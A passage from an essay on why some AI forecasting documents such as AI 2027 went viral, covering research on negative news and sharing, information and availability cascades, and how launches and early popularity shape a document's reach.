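These are relative changes, so an angrier article might have a 27 percent chance of making the list instead of 20 percent. Berger and Milkman argued that anger, anxiety and awe make people more inclined to act, while sadness makes them less so. In one of the small experiments they used to support this, 45 people read about an airline damaging a band's guitars. Those who read the more infuriating version rated their willingness to share it at 5.7 out of 7, compared with 3.4 for the milder version.

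Berger and Milkman also found that positive articles did better than negative ones, but later research on social media suggests the opposite. Watson, van der Linden and colleagues (2024), in *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, matched 95,282 articles from four British and American news sites with 579 million posts on Facebook and Twitter. Negative articles got 1.91 times as many shares overall, with 98 percent more on Facebook and 34 percent more on Twitter. The New York Times most emailed list, which Berger and Milkman studied, may have favoured pleasant articles because 40 percent of sharing from the Times was with relatives.

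Negative headlines also attract slightly more clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023) analysed more than 105,000 headlines from the website Upworthy, which had shown different headlines for the same stories. One negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3 percent, while positive words lowered it by about 1 percent.

These results support the clearest pattern in the comparison of nine documents, which was that a threat helps an AI document spread. They also suggest that Shumer was wise to combine an alarming message with practical advice. But none of these effects is nearly large enough to explain why one scenario gets millions of views and another gets almost none. Even doubling the number of shares would leave most documents obscure, unless the extra shares happened to start a much larger cascade.

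### When a crowd is copying itself

In an information cascade, people follow the decisions of those before them instead of their own evidence. Suppose a claim is false, people give their opinions on it one after another, and each has private evidence that points to the right answer 70 percent of the time. There is a 9 percent chance (0.3 × 0.3) that the first two people are both misled and say the claim is true. Even if the third person has evidence that it is false, that is one piece of evidence against two, so it is reasonable to agree with the others. The fourth person learns nothing from the third's agreement and does the same, as does everyone afterwards.

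If the first two people disagree, their opinions cancel out and the next two start from the same position. Both people in a pair are right 49 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both are wrong 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). A cascade starts only when a pair agrees, which happens 58 percent of the time, so about 16 percent of cascades settle on the wrong answer (0.09 ÷ 0.58). Because a million people can end up believing a claim based on two people's evidence, the size of the crowd adds no support for the claim, though it is no reason to reject it either, since true claims start cascades too.

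The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a related process, the availability cascade, in 1999. People tend to judge a risk by how easily they can think of an example. News coverage makes examples easier to remember, so the risk seems more likely, people talk about it more, and journalists cover it again. Some people who have doubts keep quiet because they don't want to seem foolish or heartless. Campaigners can start such a cascade deliberately. Kuran and Sunstein worried that cascades would lead governments to spend heavily on minor dangers, but recognised that they can also draw attention to a serious danger that people have neglected.

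The AI documents fit this description in part. A story about stolen AI and a biological weapon is easy to remember, and Aschenbrenner's claim that a few hundred people understood the future made doubters look slow. The fall in share prices gave journalists a reason to repeat Citrini's story to people who hadn't read it. But critics of all these documents quickly disagreed in public, and some drew large audiences of their own.

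View counts are poor evidence of belief. In *The Psychology of Virality*, Rathje and Van Bavel (2025) reviewed research on why information spreads and concluded that people often don't like the content that gets shared most. Neither the audience for *AI 2027* nor the publicity campaign behind it shows whether superhuman AI will arrive on the scenario's schedule. That question depends on the arguments and on what AI can do.

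### What a launch can change

A launch can change the size of the first audience, and an early lead can grow. In the example of the two essays, suppose A starts with three readers instead of one. When the essays have 100 readers between them, A is behind B only about 12 percent of the time, compared with about half the time when both start with one reader.

In an experiment with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) showed people false download counts that made the least popular songs look like the most popular. Most songs' false popularity became real over time, but according to Epstein and colleagues, the best songs eventually recovered and people downloaded fewer songs overall. Coverage from a newspaper, a podcast and a famous blogger on the same day can likewise make it look as if everybody is reading a document. Looking popular should help a good document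 more reliably than a weak one, and it could put people off the subject if the document disappoints them.

Authors have much less control over what happens next. The *AI 2027* team could give Roose and Patel early access, but it couldn't arrange for YouTube to recommend Floyd's video to millions of people or for Vance to mention the scenario. A successful launch also doesn't guarantee another, even for a team with more experience and a larger following, as *AI 2040* seems to show.

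If so much depends on luck, it may help to publish more often. Five independent attempts with a 10 percent chance each have a 41 percent chance of producing at least one success. Publishing that often is realistic for an essayist like Shumer, but not for a team writing something as long as *AI 2027*. The attempts also wouldn't be fully independent, because readers who had seen four alarming forecasts from the same author might ignore the fifth.
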